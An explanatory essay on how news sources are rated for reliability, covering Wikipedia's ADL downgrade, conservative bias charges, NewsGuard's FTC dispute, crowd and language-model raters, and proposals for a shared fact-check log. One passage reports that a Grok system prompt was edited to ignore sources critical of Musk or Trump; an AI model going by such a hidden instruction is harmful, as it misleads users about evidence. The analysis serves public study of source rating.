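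The discussion ended in June with a separate rating for each subject. Editors rated the ADL generally unreliable on the conflict, including when it labels pro-Palestinian activists antisemitic. They considered it roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved. They accepted its database as evidence that a symbol exists and for simple facts about the symbol, but not for complicated matters such as its history. The ADL kept its good rating on other subjects, such as American hate groups.

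An administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it. Editors also objected that the ADL had begun counting some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents and used a definition of antisemitism that critics consider too broad. They mentioned statements by its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, that its staff had criticised.

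The ADL called the downgrade part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, warned that American Jews worried about rising antisemitism would have a real problem if journalists began to ignore the ADL's data. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, replied that it does not intervene in editors' decisions about sources.

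Some of this dispute is about facts and some is about definitions. Suppose the ADL counts 1,000 incidents in a year, and 300 of them are protests that count as antisemitic only under its own definition. If all 1,000 happened as described, the count is accurate by that definition, but someone using a narrower one would count 700. Fact-checking can't settle which definition is better. An AI system could report the figure, state the definition and say how many incidents depend on it. It should also warn users that a change in counting method can make incidents appear to rise. Fact-checkers could, however, confirm or refute the charge of unretracted misinformation.

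The Foundation's refusal to intervene protects editors from donors and lobby groups, but it means the ADL can appeal only to the same community of volunteers. Even Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales has no special power over articles. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes how Wales complained in November 2025 that the article "Gaza genocide" was not neutral, and editors told him to argue his case like anyone else.

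Control can still shift gradually as people leave. Sverrir Steinsson's *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023) traces this on English Wikipedia, where the neutrality rule was ambiguous about how to treat pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In early disputes, editors who wanted articles to reject such claims openly tended to win. Many of their opponents became discouraged and left, or were forced out. This made later disputes easier to win, and the winners' reading of the rule became the normal one.

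Steinsson concludes that Wikipedia became more reliable as a result. He also says that its content came to be seen as leaning liberal in US politics, and that the group that shrank included editors more supportive of conservatism. The same process could entrench a worse group. A 2021 assessment commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation found that a small group of nationalist administrators had controlled Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade. English Wikipedia has far more editors, so it would be much harder to take over.

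### The charge of bias against conservative outlets

The Media Research Center, a conservative group, calls Wikipedia's perennial sources list a blacklist of right-leaning outlets. *The Forward*, a Jewish newspaper, reported in January 2025 that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify and target Wikipedia editors it accused of abusing their position. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated and blacklisted Heritage's website. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, proposed in September 2025 that the site abolish its source blacklists.

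Wales defends the list as quality control. He said Wikipedia should not be "pandering to this raging mob of the moment", according to *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC* (Olohan, 2025), a hostile account on the Media Research Center's site. Defenders can also point out that editors rate the conservative *Daily Telegraph* generally reliable and the left-wing Daily Kos generally unreliable, and have deprecated the left-wing sites Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone.

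These examples show that politics does not determine every rating, but editors could still be stricter with one side. Outside ratings give the critics some support. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) combined several sets of expert ratings into a score from 0 to 1. The conservative Daily Caller scored 0.47 and Daily Kos 0.41, yet Wikipedia gives the Daily Caller the lower rating. MSNBC scored 0.59 and Fox News 0.53, but Wikipedia rates MSNBC (now MS NOW) generally reliable and Fox generally unreliable on politics and science.

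Two pairs of outlets are not a fair sample, though, and the combined score also reflects qualities other than accuracy, such as political balance. A better test would have checkers with different politics score a random sample of each outlet's claims against primary evidence, without knowing which outlet published them. If conservative outlets were as accurate as higher-rated liberal outlets, this would be good evidence that the ratings are biased.

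The test should focus on outlets near the boundary between two ratings, because averages can mislead. Suppose editors reject every outlet that is right less than 80% of the time. The rejected liberal outlets are right 78% and 76% of the time, and the rejected conservative ones 55% and 45%. The averages are 77% and 50%, so the editors would seem stricter with liberals even though they applied the same standard to everyone.

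In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues tried to keep experts' politics from affecting their results. They found that Twitter users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in 2020 linked to more low-quality news than users who had shared a pro-Biden one, even when only Republican members of the public rated the news sites. Some of the difference in quality therefore seems real, but the researchers did not test whether Wikipedia's ratings match it.

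### Rating firms

NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the US Federal Trade Commission, describes how the company rates news sites. Its analysts judge each site on nine criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false claims, corrects errors and discloses its owners. Some criteria are worth more points than others, and the maximum score is 100. Publishers can comment before NewsGuard publishes a rating. NewsGuard then publishes the rating with an explanation, any relevant comments and the site's rating history.

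NewsGuard gives publishers a clearer way to object than Wikipedia does. It reports that more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after discussions with its staff. However, a site that gains points by naming its owner has become more transparent, but not necessarily more accurate. An AI system that needs likelihood ratios should use the individual criteria rather than the total score.

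NewsGuard sells its ratings to readers and advertisers, so it has a reason to keep them happy. It also restricts what others may publish, so Lin and colleagues could print only five of its ratings and had to leave the ratings out of their combined score. Researchers can study the data, but the public cannot check their calculations against the full list.

Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 web domains. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Experts therefore agree fairly well about which sites are better, though they sometimes differ widely on individual sites. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the progressive site Common Dreams received 0.75 from Media Bias Fact Check but 0.03 from a group of professional fact-checkers.

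The raters also use different scales. NewsGuard treats a site that scores below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. Media Bias Fact Check uses a ten-point scale on which higher scores are worse, as *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* explains. If an operator applied a cutoff of 0.60 to each rescaled set, 80% of the sites rated by the fact-checkers would fail, compared with 29% of those rated by another firm, Ad Fontes Media. This is partly because the two sets cover different sites.

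Combining ratings reduces the effect of one rater's bias but, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, preserves any bias that all the raters share. The sets of ratings are also not fully independent, since the Iffy Index draws on Media Bias Fact Check's ratings. Agreement between those two is therefore weak evidence that their ratings are correct.

Lin and colleagues suggest recalculating the combined score regularly and treating a fall as a sign that a site is getting worse. This would help track drift if the raters kept their work up to date. If four of the six had last examined a newspaper before its sale, the combined score would fall late and by too little.

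### Crowds and language models as raters

Ordinary readers can rate news outlets well. For *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites that were mainstream, highly partisan or known for fabricated stories. Republicans trusted mainstream sites less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than the other sites. When the researchers weighted the two parties equally, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

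However, the crowd became much less accurate when the researchers excluded ratings from people who did not know the site. People tend to distrust unfamiliar names, which helped here because many of the bad sites were obscure. The same tendency would penalise a good community radio station that few people have heard of, which is testimonial injustice again. It would also do little to expose a captured newspaper, because people still recognise its name.

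An operator could have members of the public rate individual articles, then combine the ratings into a track record for each outlet. A decline in reliability would show in the ratings of recent articles. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), members of the public each judged 20 articles from a set of 207, reading only the headline and opening. Small, politically balanced groups agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. But readers who see so little of an article mostly judge whether it sounds plausible, so a captured newspaper could still fool them.

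Crowd ratings also need protection from organised voting. The social network X shows a reader-written note on a post only if people who usually disagree both find the note helpful, which makes it harder for one side to control which notes appear. Phan Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, found with 102 participants that fact-checks from crowds and from experts both reduced confidence in misinformation. That measures how persuasive the checks are, and a wrong check could be persuasive too. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* links a note's helpfulness to the political balance of the sources it cites. Somebody has to judge that balance, so crowds may also depend on other raters.

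Language models could rate far more sites than people can. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with those of human experts. All nine showed a liberal bias by default, and telling a model to take a partisan role shifted its ratings strongly towards that side. Newer models may do better, but ratings from memory will still go out of date.

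### AI companies' written rules

AI companies publish some principles about sources. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave, asks for "appropriate skepticism" towards unreliable websites. It also tells Claude to follow the evidence even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". This would help when a trusted agency such as the CDC changes its position without new evidence. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, asks models to describe significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support.

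Neither document lists reliable sources or explains how a publisher could challenge a model's judgment. Without such a list, a model can consider each case, but outsiders cannot tell whether it treats two newspapers with the same record the same way.

Instructions about sources can also change quickly and without notice. Editing one line of a prompt takes far less effort than winning a two-month debate on Wikipedia. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

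Licensing deals create another conflict of interest. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp to use its journalism. *The Wall Street Journal*, a News Corp newspaper, said the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. It covers the *Journal*, which Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable, and *The Sun*, which they have deprecated. A company that has paid for articles has a reason to show them to users, and may hesitate to give a partner's articles less weight.

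Companies may license the outlets they consider best, so a licensing deal does not prove favouritism. Researchers could test for favouritism by comparing how often a chatbot cites an outlet before and after a deal, with similar outlets that have no deal as a control. Companies could make this easier by publishing the dates of their deals and of any changes to how they rank sources.

### Government pressure on Wikipedia

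In August 2025, the House Oversight Committee (2025) asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records about attempts to manipulate Wikipedia. It sought the names, internet addresses and activity logs of editors disciplined by Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers. The House committee cited one report on pro-Russian manipulation and another on bias against Israel, which the ADL had published nine months after Wikipedia's editors downgraded the ADL as a source on Israel.

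Organised manipulation is a threat, and a legislature may have good reasons to study it. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argues that Congress has no constitutional authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. Demanding names could also discourage honest volunteers from joining disputes about powerful organisations. According to NBC Palm Springs (2025), the Foundation said it was reviewing the request. No public outcome was known as of early December 2026.

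In October 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also wrote to the Foundation about alleged left-wing bias, including in its ratings of sources.

### The FTC and NewsGuard

The FTC enforces American competition and consumer law. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in May 2025 the agency demanded records on NewsGuard's methods, communications and employees going back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then asked the agency to withdraw the demand in January 2026 and sued it in February.

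The lawsuit also challenges a condition that the FTC placed on the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic. The condition restricts them from steering advertisements according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". NewsGuard says that Newsmax, a conservative network that it rated poorly, lobbied for the condition.

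In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson denied retaliating against NewsGuard for its ratings. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists to withhold advertising from some outlets, and NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with outstanding demands. The concern is reasonable in principle, because if every large ad agency used one list, a mistaken rating could cost a newspaper much of its income. But the merger condition restricts the use of judgments about accuracy even when they are correct.

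In April 2026, three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted similar restrictions, although advertisers can still explicitly ask for such judgments to guide their spending. The FTC then dropped its demand for records. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a judge refused to block the agency's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed immediately and argued in June that the investigation had restricted its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges have since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm. No ruling was known as of early December 2026.

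An investigation can weaken a rater even if it ends without a penalty. According to Ferguson's order, NewsGuard said that complying had cost it more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. Courts sometimes intervene before an investigation ends. The watchdog group Media Matters won an order in August 2025 blocking a related FTC investigation, and a divided appeals panel left that order in place, as MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reports.

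The FTC has also turned to AI companies, inviting comments in July 2026 on a draft policy statement about AI accuracy. Techdirt, a critic of the policy, predicts that it would let the agency punish companies for answers the agency considers "woke". To judge whether AI answers are accurate, the agency must rely on some sources over others. Governments also publish statistics and health advice, so an official who can penalise raters may be able to protect a captured agency from a lower rating.

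### One list, several lists or the user's choice

A single shared list would make the best use of scarce checks. Ten checks leave a newspaper's reliability very uncertain. If five companies pool ten checks each and find 40 of the 50 claims correct, the plausible range narrows to between 67% and 89%. Publishers would also need to appeal in only one place. But anyone who gained control of the list would control how much weight each source gets in every system that used it, and a mistake would affect all of them at once. Google's demotion of Grokipedia, which seems to have changed what several AI tools cited, shows how one decision could affect many systems.

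Several competing lists would be harder for an outside group to control than a single list, and differences between them would show where ratings need checking. However, their publishers might compete to please customers instead of being accurate. An AI company could choose the list that rates its licensing partners most highly, and users might not object, since in Yang's earlier study of AI search the quality of cited outlets had no significant effect on which answers people preferred.

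Letting users choose who rates sources respects real disagreements, such as how to define antisemitism, and makes it harder for a company or government to impose one view on everyone. But people may choose raters who agree with them, and two readers who trust different sources can move further apart after reading the same reports. Many people will also never open the settings, so whoever sets the default will decide for them.

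These options conflict less if companies share the checks but not the ratings. A public log could record each claim, its date, the evidence and the verdict, with claims chosen at random so that nobody can pick only a newspaper's worst errors. NewsGuard, Wikipedia's editors and AI companies could calculate their own ratings from the log, and anyone could see when a rating did not fit the record. Users could choose which definitions to apply and which outlets to see, but their choices would not change how often a newspaper had been right. Someone would still have to pay the checkers, and a funder with an interest in the verdicts could try to influence the people making them. Having several funders with opposing interests, and occasional rechecks by outsiders, would make that harder.
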